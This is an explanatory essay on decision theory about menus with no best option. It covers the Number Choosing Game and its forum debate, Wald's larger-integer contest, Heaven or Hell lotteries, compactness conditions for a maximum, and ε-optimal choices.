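# Unbounded utility and why there may be no most rational agent

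## What it means for one agent to be more rational than another

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. On the standard account, a rational agent takes the best option available. But some problems have no best option, because for every option there is a better one. Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive a benefit of that size. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one. Philosophers have described other such problems, including a wine that improves for as long as its owner leaves it unopened and a creator who could always have made a better world.

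If two agents facing one of these problems are alike except that one names 10 and the other names 11, the second seems more rational. A third who names 12 seems more rational still. If this ranking continues without end, no agent is the most rational, and it becomes unclear what "perfectly rational" could mean. Whether the ranking holds depends on what the numbers measure and on what makes one agent more rational than another.

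### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. To find the utility of Bangkok, we offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

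The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. Any two utility scales for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive, much as multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. So a utility of 1,000 is neither large nor small in itself. Changing the scale preserves the order of the outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and whether the utilities have an upper limit, since no such conversion can give an upper limit to utilities that had none.

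The free choice of scale also means that one person's 10 and another person's 10 need not stand for equally strong preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rules out comparisons between people without further assumptions. To be ranked by utility, two agents should have the same preferences, so that one scale works for both.

Often an agent does not know which outcome an option will bring. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

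EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability if the agent chooses A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If she leaves it and the weather stays dry, she gets a utility of 10 by luck, but she still chose the worse option.

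The order in which she ranks the outcomes does not settle her choice by itself. If the utilities were 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

### Menus with and without a best option

A menu is the set of options open to an agent in one decision problem. The walker's menu originally had two options, with expected utilities of 5 and 4. The maximum of a set of numbers is the highest number in the set, here 5. The supremum is the lowest number that no member of the set exceeds. It is also 5 here, and the two are equal in any finite set. But the infinite set 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, where each step closes half of the remaining gap to 1, has a supremum of 1 and no maximum, because no member is equal to 1. The set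 1, 2, 3 and so on has no finite upper limit, so mathematicians call its supremum infinite.

The best option on a menu is the one with the highest expected utility, or any of those tied for highest. A finite menu always has a best option, which an agent can find by comparing the first two options, keeping the better one (or either, if they tie), comparing that with the third, and so on through the menu. With expected utilities of 3, 8 and 5, the agent keeps 8 over 3 and then 8 over 5. A menu of n options takes n − 1 comparisons, and the option left at the end is at least as good as all the others.

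This method relies on two assumptions about preference. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border 2012) describes a chooser who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and so has no best option among the three. Ranking options by finite expected utilities rules out such cycles, so any finite menu has at least one best option.

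The comparisons never end on an infinite menu, and Dean warns in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of microeconomics lecture slides, that such a menu may have no best option. Dean adds that certain conditions on the menu and the preferences guarantee that one exists.

People use "unbounded" and "infinite" loosely in this area, and four different things can hide behind the words.

| What is at issue | Example | Is there a best option? |
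|---|---|---|
| An unbounded utility function | Each further good day adds 1 to utility, without limit | It depends on the menu |
| A menu whose utilities have no upper bound | 1, 2, 3, … | No |
| A menu with a finite supremum that no option reaches | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | No |
| An outcome of infinite utility | Eternal life, as Pascal valued it | Yes, if some option secures it |

An agent's preferences have an unbounded utility function if every outcome has a finite utility but, for any finite limit, some conceivable outcome exceeds it. Suppose an agent values each additional good day as much as the last. If she can choose 3, 5 or 8 good days, she should choose 8, even though she would prefer a million. An unbounded utility function causes no problem when she has finitely many options and each has a finite expected utility (a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes may not have one). The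 problem arises when she can choose 1 day, 2 days, 3 days and so on without end, because for every option there is a better one.

Even an agent whose utility is bounded above can face a menu with no best option. She can never face options worth 1, 2, 3, …, but she can face options worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. After a few steps along that menu, she has almost nothing left to gain, whereas if an agent stops at 8 on the whole-number menu, there is no limit to how much more she could have gained.

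The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rivals to expected utility, treats infinite utility separately from utilities that are finite but unbounded. The standard example of infinite utility is the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who gave eternal life with God an infinite value. On that view, even a tiny probability that God exists is reason enough to bet on God's existence. Ordinary expected utility theory excludes such an outcome because it requires every utility to be a real number, and infinity is not one.

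The traveller's lottery would no longer work if Cardiff were infinitely good, with Amsterdam still at 0 and Bangkok at 3/4. Any chance of Cardiff above zero would make the lottery infinitely good, and a chance of zero would make it worth nothing. No lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam would then be exactly as good as Bangkok, so the method that gave the utilities their meaning would fail. The menu 1, 2, 3, … doesn't have this problem, because every option on it has a finite utility. Adding an option that was sure to bring infinite utility would give the menu the best option it lacks.

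### From options to agents

For ranking purposes, an agent is a complete pattern of choice, with one option selected in every decision problem it might face. *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 forum essay, ranks such agents using very few assumptions. One agent is more rational than another if it gets more expected utility in one problem and the two choose alike in all others. Because they choose alike elsewhere, no other merit or fault affects the comparison.

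In a world with just two decision problems, suppose an agent can get 5 or 4 in the first, as the walker could, and 1, 2 or 3 in the second. We can represent each agent by its pair of results. Then (5, 3) is more rational than (5, 2), which is more rational than (4, 2). The definition does not directly compare (5, 3) with (4, 2), because they differ in both problems, but if the ranking is transitive, (5, 3) is also more rational than (4, 2). The agents (5, 2) and (4, 3) are unranked, since each does better than the other in one problem. Comparing their totals, which are both 7, would require deciding how much each problem counts, and the definition leaves that open.

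Now suppose the menu in the second problem is 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The agents (5, 1), (5, 2), (5, 3), … form an infinite ascending chain, an endless sequence in which each member ranks above the one before it. Such a chain has no top member, just as there is no greatest integer, because adding 1 to any integer gives a greater one.

However, an endless series of ever more rational agents does not by itself show that no agent is the most rational, because an agent outside the series may outrank all of its members. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … has no largest member, for example, but the set that also includes 1 does. But any agent that faces the second problem ends up with some finite number n, and an agent that chooses n + 1 there and makes the same choices everywhere else outranks it, provided that such an agent is possible. This holds however well the first agent chooses in its other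 problems, so a single problem without a best option is enough to show that no agent is the most rational.

The claim that there is no most rational agent also depends on defining the more rational agent as the one who makes the better choice. On a finite menu, hardly anyone would object to calling an agent who takes a worse option less rational, since she could have taken the best one. On the endless menu, every agent unavoidably takes an option that is worse than another. Someone may therefore accept that 11 is a better choice than 10 and still deny that the agent who chooses 11 is more rational. Much of the philosophical disagreement about these cases is over whether making a better choice makes an agent more rational.

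### Unbeaten agents and best agents

"The most rational agent" could mean an agent that is at least as rational as every other, or one that is unbeaten, meaning that no other agent is more rational. These meanings coincide if every two agents can be compared, because an unbeaten agent must then be at least as rational as each of the others. They can differ if some agents cannot be compared. Suppose the only agents are (5, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 2). The first two are both unbeaten, but neither is at least as rational as the other.

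Economists apply the same distinction to options. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option "maximal" if no other is better and "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other. In his example, Ashraf can prevent terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, with no one in it killed, or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. However carefully he reasons, he may find neither outcome at least as good as the other. This differs from a tie, which a slight improvement to either option would break. Someone who cannot rank a military career against the priesthood, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, will probably still be unable to rank them after a small rise in army pay.

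Sen thinks Ashraf may reasonably choose either course. In his view, an option that no other option beats is good enough for reasoned choice, and looking for one that is at least as good as all the others is often a mistake. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) also makes the practical point that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen's weaker standard helps when some options can't be compared, but not with 1, 2, 3, …, where every pair of options can be compared and each option has a better one above it. Any agent who chooses from that menu is therefore beaten by one who chooses a higher number.

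The usual definitions of a rational agent require it to choose a best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood prefers to speak of expected goodness rather than utility, but he describes the standard view as saying that a rational agent chooses an option only if its expected utility is at least as high as that of every alternative she believes she has. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, the decision maker chooses as if trying to pick a best available element, and the accompanying theorem covers only finite sets of options.

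All of this works only where a best option exists. On the menu 1, 2, 3, …, no act fits the slogan, and an agent who must choose violates Wedgwood's condition whatever she does. Border defines a rational choice as the set of options on a menu that are at least as good as all the others, and his general definition of choice explicitly allows that set to be empty, as it is on this menu. An empty set gives no guidance to an agent who has to name a number, so we need another definition of ideal rationality to say whether she chose rationally.

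## Naming any number and receiving that much utility

In the simplest problem with no best option, an agent names a number and receives that much utility. Armstrong (2013) posed it on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. An immortal agent names any natural number to Omega, a godlike being who appears in many such thought experiments. Omega gives the agent that much utility and compensates it for any time and effort lost while choosing, so the agent has no reason to stop at a smaller number.

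*The Number Choosing Game*, by the LessWrong user casebash, describes almost the same game as Armstrong's. (LessWrong now dates the post 29 January 2016, but readers were commenting on it by 5 January.) Armstrong concluded that some agents are better than others at problems like this. Andreas Giger, commenting on Armstrong's post, said that nobody can maximise utility where there is no maximum, just as nobody can find the largest integer. casebash, who learned of that discussion only after posting, drew the stronger conclusion that no agent is perfectly rational.

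The argument has five premises:

1. The agent may name any finite number and will receive exactly that much utility.
2. Naming a larger number costs the agent no more than naming a smaller one.
3. For every finite number there is a larger one.
4. If two agents choose alike everywhere else and one gets more utility in this game, that one is more rational.
5. An agent is perfectly rational only if no other agent is more rational.

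Therefore, no agent that faces this game is perfectly rational.

Premise 4 is the ranking of agents already described, and premises 1 to 3 ensure that every agent in the game ranks below one that names a larger number. By premise 5, none of them is perfectly rational. An agent who never finishes speaking receives nothing, so it isn't perfectly rational either. Both authors note that the problem remains even if the prize has to stay below some limit, such as 100, so premise 1 is stronger than the conclusion needs.

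### Time, payment and a finite universe

Premise 2 drew many of the complaints. Long numbers take time to say, and the commenter kithpendragon pointed out that an agent still pressing the 9 key when the universe ends will get nothing. In reply, *The Number Choosing Game* stipulates that the players are celestial beings who can name any number without effort. If that is too much to accept, a device can compensate them exactly for the extra speaking. Another commenter, Dagon, thought that a cost of zero made the problem meaningless, because a rational agent divides the expected benefit of carrying on by its expected cost. In response, casebash argued that an agent offered 100 utility for nothing should take it, and that an agent that can't do so because it can't divide by zero is far from rational.

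An ordinary penalty for speaking would still leave no best option. If the speaker loses 1 utility per digit, saying 99 brings 97 and saying 999 brings 996, and the gains keep growing because each further 9 makes the number about ten times as large. A risk of dying mid-number makes little difference. With a 1% chance of death during each digit, one more 9 still raises the expected utility nearly tenfold. A hard deadline does create a best option, because it leaves only finitely many options. Someone who has time for exactly 1,000 digits should say 1,000 nines. casebash accepts that in our universe, where lives are finite, some choice strikes the best balance between speaking time and reward.

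One objection to premise 1 is that no host could pay. TheMajor, another commenter, said that it would take infinite evidence to prove that the host can keep handing out larger amounts. This is a good reason to doubt any such offer, but doubt does not always give the agent a reason to stop. If the chance of payment is 1 in 100 whatever number the agent names, the expected utility of naming x is x/100, and larger numbers are still better. For the agent to have a reason to stop, the chance of payment has to fall faster than the prize grows. Suppose the chance is 1/(1 + (x/100)²), which gives 80% for 50, 50% for 100 and 20% for 200. The expected utilities are then 40, 50 and 40, and 100 is the best number to name. So the objection works if larger promises become less credible quickly enough, which may well be true of real promises. casebash answers that the players in the story know the host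 will pay.

Usul argued that a universe with finite time, matter and energy has a greatest possible utility, so an agent could aim for that. This is also an objection to premise 1, because if the universe can be in only finitely many states, each of finite utility, the host cannot give more utility than the best state has. casebash replied that the game takes place in an infinite universe.

A second version of the game tries to do without one. In *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* (2016), which casebash posted on 9 January, the agent names the amount of suffering that the host will relieve. The amount that exists is finite, but the agent doesn't know what it is, and there might be more than any number the agent names. The commenter gjm objected that a host who guarantees to meet every possible demand needs an infinite amount of suffering to relieve. That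 is correct, but the host could instead relieve as much as there is, up to the number named. Suppose the agent thinks that the amount is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Naming 1, 2 or 3 gives an expected 1, 1.5 or 1.75 units of relief, respectively. Naming a larger number always brings the expected relief closer to 2 but never reaches it, so the agent still has no best option. An agent that knew some upper limit to the suffering could name that limit.

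None of this undermines casebash's conclusion that the existence of perfect rationality does not follow from the laws of logic alone. casebash warns at the start of the post that it makes no claim about the real world, and leaves open whether anything follows for our universe. ChristianKl found a result about such a remote possible world uninteresting. The follow-up describes a modest use for it. Economists and game theorists often assume perfectly rational agents, and casebash thinks anyone who does so should first show that the problems they are studying allow such agents. This is easy when there are finitely many options with known, finite utilities.

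### The charge that the task is impossible

Other critics accepted the game but denied that its players are less than perfectly rational. Usul compared the agent to Achilles, who cannot catch the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. On this view, failing to choose the highest number is not a failure of rationality, because no such number exists. This is an objection to premise 5, which makes perfection depend on choosing the highest-ranked option even when there isn't one.

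casebash replied that the game never asks the agent to do anything impossible, such as making a word out of the letters Q and K. An agent that names 10 could have named 11, and nothing stood in its way. This is a fair point about 10, and about every other number taken singly. But an agent that takes the advice and names 11 faces the same complaint about 12. For each choice there was something better to do, and yet nothing the agent could have done would have put it beyond criticism. The reply therefore supports premise 4, the claim that naming 11 is more rational than naming 10, better than it supports premise 5.

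The commenter dxu made a related charge, that the argument begs the question. If "rational" means "maximising utility", then describing a world with no maximum already rules out rational agents, much as describing an unstoppable force rules out immovable objects. The conclusion does follow quickly from the definition, which casebash had called contentious from the start. gjm made the complaint most precisely, arguing that one course of action can be more rational than another even if none is the most rational, so we needn't define rationality as always taking the best action. casebash agreed that actions could be compared this way but kept the definition. By then both sides accepted that the ranking had no top, and they disagreed only about whether "perfect" should mean being at the top of it. Some other definitions of perfection would let an agent play this game and still be perfect.

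Vaniver, commenting on *The Number Choosing Game*, thought mathematicians had dealt with the matter long ago. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity under given constraints, and it can end in three ways. Finding the largest x that is at most 5 has an optimal solution, 5. Finding the largest x that is both at least 3 and at most 2 is infeasible, because no x qualifies. Finding the largest x that is at least 0 is unbounded. The number game is also unbounded, and Vaniver thought we should mark it as unsolvable, note the reason, and move on.

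Silver_Swift replied that an agent in the game can call the problem unsolvable but will still have to pick a number. Richard Kennaway disagreed, arguing that nobody has to pick anything because the situation isn't real. But we can ask what someone should do in a hypothetical situation, and decision theory mostly consists of such questions. "Unbounded" correctly describes the set of options but doesn't select one. An agent that answered "unbounded" and walked away would get 0, which is worse than naming 1. So Vaniver's point shows that the absence of a maximum is mathematically ordinary, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do.

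### How the price of playing changes the choice

An agent that picks a number can behave strangely if it has to pay to play. Suppose it always names 1,000 and pays in tokens, each worth 1 utility to whoever holds it. It will refuse to pay 1,200 tokens for the game because it would lose 200 utility, even though it could pay 1,200, name 5,000 and gain 3,800 overall.

The follow-up post suggests giving the agent a rule that raises its number by the amount of utility it gives up to play. If the agent would have named 1,000 when giving up nothing, it names 1,050 when it gives up 50 and 2,200 when it gives up 1,200. Either way, it finishes 1,000 ahead and never has to turn a game down.

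It is strange for the price to influence which number the agent names, because the agent has already paid it and it does not affect what any number will bring. On a menu with a best option, a price already paid should make no difference. If three options are worth 3, 5 and 8 and the agent has paid 2, they are now worth 1, 3 and 6, and the third is still the best. Subtracting 50 from every option on the endless menu leaves their order unchanged too. If 1,050 is worth naming after paying 50, the agent could also have named it when the game was free, and it would have beaten 1,000 by the same amount. Yet an agent must either let the past payment influence its choice or have a fixed number that it names whatever the price. With a fixed number, it will turn down games that cost more than that number, even though it could have made a profit by naming a higher one.

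A trader can profit from the price-adding rule. Before the agent names 1,050, the trader offers 1,051 for the right to play. The agent accepts, since this is 1 more than it would have received. The trader then offers to sell the right back for 2,051, and the agent accepts again because under its rule it will come out ahead at any price.

| Step | Agent's tokens so far | Number it would now name | Total if it plays now |
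|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the game for 50 | −50 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Sells it for 1,051 | 1,001 | | |
| Buys it back for 2,051 | −1,050 | 3,051 | 2,001 |
| Sells it for 3,052 | 2,002 | | |
| Buys it back for 4,052 | −2,050 | 5,052 | 3,002 |

The trader gains 1,000 in each round and can go on for as long as it likes. (In casebash's own example the mark-up is about a billion.) This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to an agent but together leave it poorer. Someone with circular preferences, like the chooser in Border's example, can lose money this way by paying a little for each swap. The agent in the table, however, does not get poorer. If it plays at the end, it has gained 2,002 from the two rounds of trading, and the host bears the whole cost. The agent also didn't need the trader, because after paying 50 at the start it could have named 3,052 and finished with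 the same 3,002. As casebash notes, an agent that saw the offers coming could just raise its number.

Other rules lead to odder behaviour. An agent that names twice the price it paid makes 50 from a game that costs 50 and 500 from a game that costs 500, so it would gain by paying someone a small bribe to charge it the higher price. The holder of a game can also sell it to several buyers at once. If three buyers want 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, the holder can name 6,500, pay them all and keep 500. casebash concludes that if such agents count as perfectly rational, perfect rationality is very different from what we expected. The trades show that an agent choosing from this menu has no reason to stay at a particular number, such as 1,000, and that a trivial change in circumstances is enough to change its choice. They do not show that these agents are being exploited.

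### Two players and the larger integer

A contest between two players needs only a single fixed prize, so no host has to provide rewards without limit. Each player secretly writes down a positive integer, and the larger integer wins. The statistician Abraham Wald described this contest in *Generalization of a theorem by v. Neumann* (1945). In the version that *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) takes from Wald, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie. A large number is useful here only for winning.

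Writing x + 1 instead of x never hurts and sometimes helps. It turns a tie into a win if the opponent wrote x, and a loss into a tie if the opponent wrote x + 1. A player who is certain her opponent will not go above 100 can write 101 and be sure of winning. But suppose she thinks her opponent will write 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Writing 1, 2 or 3 then has an expected utility of −0.5, 0.25 or 0.625 respectively, and larger numbers bring it closer to 1 without reaching it. She therefore has no best number to write, even though nobody in this contest can get more than 1.

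In many contests a player can protect herself with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with a fixed probability for each option. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each throw with probability 1/3 breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows those probabilities. John von Neumann proved that every finite contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value, an average result that each player can guarantee whatever the other does. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

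The larger-integer contest has no value, as Holzman (2023) shows with a short proof in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*. Suppose the first player writes each integer s with probability p(s). These probabilities add up to 1, so for any small margin ε, such as 0.001, the running total p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … eventually passes 1 − ε. An opponent who writes any integer beyond that point wins with a probability of more than 1 − ε.

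For example, if the first player uses the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance that she writes 10 or less is 1 − 1/1024, so an opponent who writes 11 beats her more than 99.9% of the time. If she gives larger numbers more probability, the opponent just needs to write a larger number. If she writes s with probability 1/(s(s + 1)), the average of her numbers is infinite, but an opponent who writes 1,000 still beats her with probability 0.999.

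Holzman scores a win for the first player as 1 and a defeat as 0, and gives ties to the first player, which makes no difference to the result. Let π(p, q) be the first player's chance of winning if she uses the mixed strategy p and her opponent uses q. Then

sup over p of inf over q of π(p, q) = 0

inf over q of sup over p of π(p, q) = 1

where "inf" is the greatest lower bound, the counterpart of the supremum. The first line describes a contest in which she has to reveal her probabilities before her opponent chooses his, and the second a contest in which he has to reveal his first. In a finite contest the two figures are equal, and that common figure is the value. Here they are as far apart as they can be.

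Dulmage and Peck report in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that Wald also proved that a contest with bounded payoffs has a value if either player has only finitely many options. A player restricted to the integers from 1 to 100 always loses to an unrestricted opponent who writes 101, so on Wald's scoring that contest is worth −1 to the restricted player. If both are restricted, both should write 100, and the value is 0. Holzman shows that if a contest that can end only in a win or a defeat has no value, even approximately, then we can always restrict each player to some of their options so that what remains is a copy of the larger-integer contest.

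Some theorists have tried to restore a value by loosening the rules of probability. Ordinary probability theory requires the probabilities of the individual integers to add up to 1. If probabilities have to add up correctly only for finitely many separate outcomes, a strategy can give each integer a probability of 0 and the integers as a whole a probability of 1. Holzman's proof no longer applies, because the running total of the individual integers' probabilities stays at 0. But if both players use such strategies, the result depends on the order of calculation. If we fix one player's integer and average over the other's, the other player almost certainly wins, whatever integer we fixed. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, adds a rule that treats the players symmetrically and obtains a value of 0, the natural answer for a fair contest. He also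 shows that infinitely many other rules are possible, so the fair result depends on the rule he chose.

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if the players may use these strategies, meaning a set of strategies where no player can gain by switching to a definite option. In Wald's contest the first player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. They then consider only the equilibria that we can approach by giving each player a finite list of integers and making the lists longer. On finite lists each player writes the largest integer available, so the first player's payoff in the limit is 1, 0 or −1. They take a payoff of 0 to mean that the players are equally good at naming large integers, and a payoff of 1 or −1 to mean that one is better at it. Armstrong said something similar about the players of his own game. But these equilibria don't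 tell either player which integer to write, and no procedure with coins or dice that is sure to finish could carry out such a strategy, because any such procedure would give at least one integer a chance above zero.

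## Naming any number below 100

The number game can lack a best option even when the agent's utility has an upper limit. The commenter MattG suspected that the problem came from prizes that grow without limit, and some theorists argue that a rational agent's utility must be bounded anyway. In reply to MattG, casebash added a version to *The Number Choosing Game* in which the agent may name any number below 100 and receives that much utility, with no penalty for naming longer numbers. Naming 99.9 is better than naming 99, and naming 99.99 is better still. Whatever number the agent names, the number halfway between it and 100 is also allowed and gives more utility, so no option is best.

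The commenter Usul tried to get around this by naming 99.999…, with the 9s repeating. Silver_Swift answered that this is another way of writing 100, which the rules exclude. If the two numbers were different, the distance between them would have to be less than 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and no positive real number is that small. Usul then claimed, not very seriously, to believe in infinitely small distances. Some number systems do contain them, but if the agent may name 100 − δ for an infinitely small δ, it may also name 100 − δ/2, which is better.

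Armstrong had already made the same point on a smaller scale in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*. There, the agent names any number r above 0 and gets a utility of 1 − r. Naming r/2 would always have been better, and no choice reaches the supremum of 1. Armstrong attributed the problem to having infinitely many options. That is part of the explanation, because any finite set of options has a best one. But an infinite set can also have a best option, as this one would if the agent could name 0.

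One commenter thought that Armstrong's compensation for the effort of choosing came close to reintroducing unbounded utility, and preferred to assume that choosing doesn't reduce the agent's utility. The assumption matters more here than in the uncapped game, where an agent that loses a little utility for each digit still gains by adding another 9. Below 100, each further 9 adds only a tenth as much utility as the one before. If each digit takes away 0.001, saying 99.99 leaves the agent with 99.986, 99.999 leaves 99.994, and 99.9999 leaves 99.9939, so 99.999 is the best number to say. There is a best number for any fixed loss per digit, however small.

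### Heaven or Hell

In these games, each option leads to a different outcome. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that an agent who recognises only finitely many levels of utility would have no trouble with them, and then described a game that would trouble this agent as well. The agent names a whole number n, then goes to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. If Hell has a utility of 0 and Heaven a utility of 1, the expected utility of naming n is

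EU(n) = (1/n) × 0 + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 1 − 1/n

Naming 2 is worth 0.5, naming 10 is worth 0.9, and naming 100 is worth 0.99. Larger numbers are always better, but none is worth 1, the value of going to Heaven for certain. Limiting the number of outcomes therefore does not guarantee a best option, because two outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries.

A commenter on the game with the limit of 100 compared it to the coastline paradox, in which a coast seems to get longer as the ruler gets shorter, and blamed the difficulty of representing infinitely small quantities. Heaven or Hell avoids this difficulty because it needs only whole numbers and ordinary probabilities. The commenter also objected that the same argument would rule out a perfect cartographer or a perfect shot-putter, but casebash saw no reason to think that either exists.

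A stricter limit would guarantee a best option. Commenting on *The Number Choosing Game*, jimrandomh pointed out that it is enough for the agent's *expected* utilities to take only finitely many values, or for its answers to have a maximum length. Someone similarly suggested that, in Heaven or Hell, an agent with few enough levels of expected utility would be indifferent between two tiny risks. The reply was that such an agent would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions on preferences under which an agent can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent that satisfies them and prefers Heaven to Hell must prefer a greater chance of Heaven to a smaller one, however slight the difference. The traveller's lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam relied on this.

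Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post doubted that a game with bounded prizes matched any real problem. One reply described a machine that gets a utility of 1 for making one paperclip and then switching itself off, and 0 otherwise. If the machine can never be certain that it has made the paperclip, each further check may slightly raise its chance of success, so there may be no best moment to switch off. When the sceptic asked why anyone would include the switching-off condition, the reply was that a designer might think it a clever way to make sure the machine does nothing else afterwards.

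### When a menu must have a best option

The extreme value theorem guarantees a best option when the utility function is continuous and the menu is compact.

A menu of numbers is compact if it is bounded and closed. It is bounded if all its options lie between two fixed limits. It is closed if it includes every number that its options get arbitrarily close to, so it has no missing endpoints or holes. A utility function is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, so options close enough together have nearly the same utility.

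These conditions are enough to guarantee a maximum. Some sequence of options has utilities that approach the supremum. Because the menu is bounded, infinitely many of those options must cluster around some number. Because the menu is closed, the agent can choose that number. Because utility is continuous, the utility of that number must equal the supremum, so the supremum is also the maximum.

All the games so far lack a best option because their menus are not compact. A game can also lack one because utility is not continuous. Suppose the agent may name any number from 0 to 100 but gets nothing for naming 100. The menu is now compact, but utility drops from almost 100 to 0 when the number named reaches 100.

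| Game | Menu | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any number below 100 | From 0 up to 100, without 100 | Compactness: the menu is not closed, because 100 is missing |
| Name r, get 1 − r | From 0 up to 1, without 0 | Compactness: the menu is not closed, because 0 is missing |
| Heaven or Hell | 1, 2, 3, … | Compactness: the menu is not bounded |
| Any number at all | 1, 2, 3, … | Compactness: the menu is not bounded |
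| Any number up to 100, but 100 pays nothing | From 0 to 100 | Continuity: utility drops at 100 |

(Armstrong's agent may also name an r above 1, and casebash's a number below 0, but both would be poor choices, so the table leaves them out.)

The condition that fails can depend on how we describe the game. In casebash's version, we can count saying 9 forever as an option. The set of options then includes its endpoint, but that endpoint gives 0 utility, while the options leading up to it give nearly 100. The same drop occurs in problems where waiting a little longer is always better but waiting forever is worst.

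The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an agent may name any number strictly between 0 and 100 and likes 50 best. Its menu isn't compact, but it still has a best option. Utility doesn't need to be fully continuous either. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) describes a line of research that guarantees optimal policies by assuming compactness and semicontinuity, which is weaker than continuity. For utility, semicontinuity allows an option to be suddenly better than its neighbours but not suddenly worse. If naming 100 gave a utility of 150, utility would jump there, but 100 would still be the best choice.

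### Coming within ε of the supremum

An agent that cannot reach the supremum may still come close to it. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, call a policy ε-optimal if its cost is no more than ε above the lowest possible level, where ε is a small positive number. For an option a with utility U(a), the corresponding condition is

U(a) ≥ sup U − ε

Suppose ε = 0.01. In Armstrong's game the supremum is 1, so the agent needs a utility of at least 0.99 and can get it by naming 0.01 or anything smaller. In Heaven or Hell it can name 100 or any larger number. In casebash's game it must name at least 99.99.

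If the supremum is finite, there is an ε-optimal option for every ε > 0, however small. This is because sup U − ε is below the supremum, and by the definition of a supremum, for any number below it there is an option with higher utility.

The size of ε is meaningful only once we have chosen a unit of utility. Utilities in casebash's game are 100 times those in Armstrong's, so a margin of 0.01 is 100 times stricter in casebash's game. The margin is easier to interpret in Heaven or Hell, where an agent that accepts ε = 0.01 accepts at most a 1% chance of Hell.

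An ε-optimal choice limits how much utility an agent can lose by stopping, but it is not a best choice. An agent that accepts ε = 0.01 does worse than one that requires 0.001, and there is no smallest positive ε, so no agent ranks highest. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought an agent that always picks a tiny ε would be pretty good, though not optimal. Another proposed naming the reciprocal of an enormous number, collecting the utility and moving on.

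jimrandomh suggested judging a whole series of decisions instead. On this proposal, a series is optimal if, for any decision the agent could make, the series contains one that is at least as good. The series 99, 99.9, 99.99, … passes this test. But the host in the game wants one number, and an agent that has such a series still has to decide where to stop.

In the uncapped game, the supremum is infinite, so no option is within 0.01 of it, or even within a billion. Giger had said that we can get arbitrarily close to the largest integer, but a reply on the same page pointed out that we are still infinitely far away however high we go.

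Bertsekas and Shreve add a clause for infinite cases. Converted from costs to utilities, it counts an option as ε-optimal if its utility is at least 1/ε, so with ε = 0.01 the agent can name 100. A smaller ε still requires a better choice, which makes the clause useful for stating general theorems. But it doesn't limit how much the agent gives up by stopping, and it depends on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. Doubling all the utilities makes 50 good enough, and adding 100 to them instead makes every number good enough, although neither change affects the agent's preferences.

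### Policies that are nearly best

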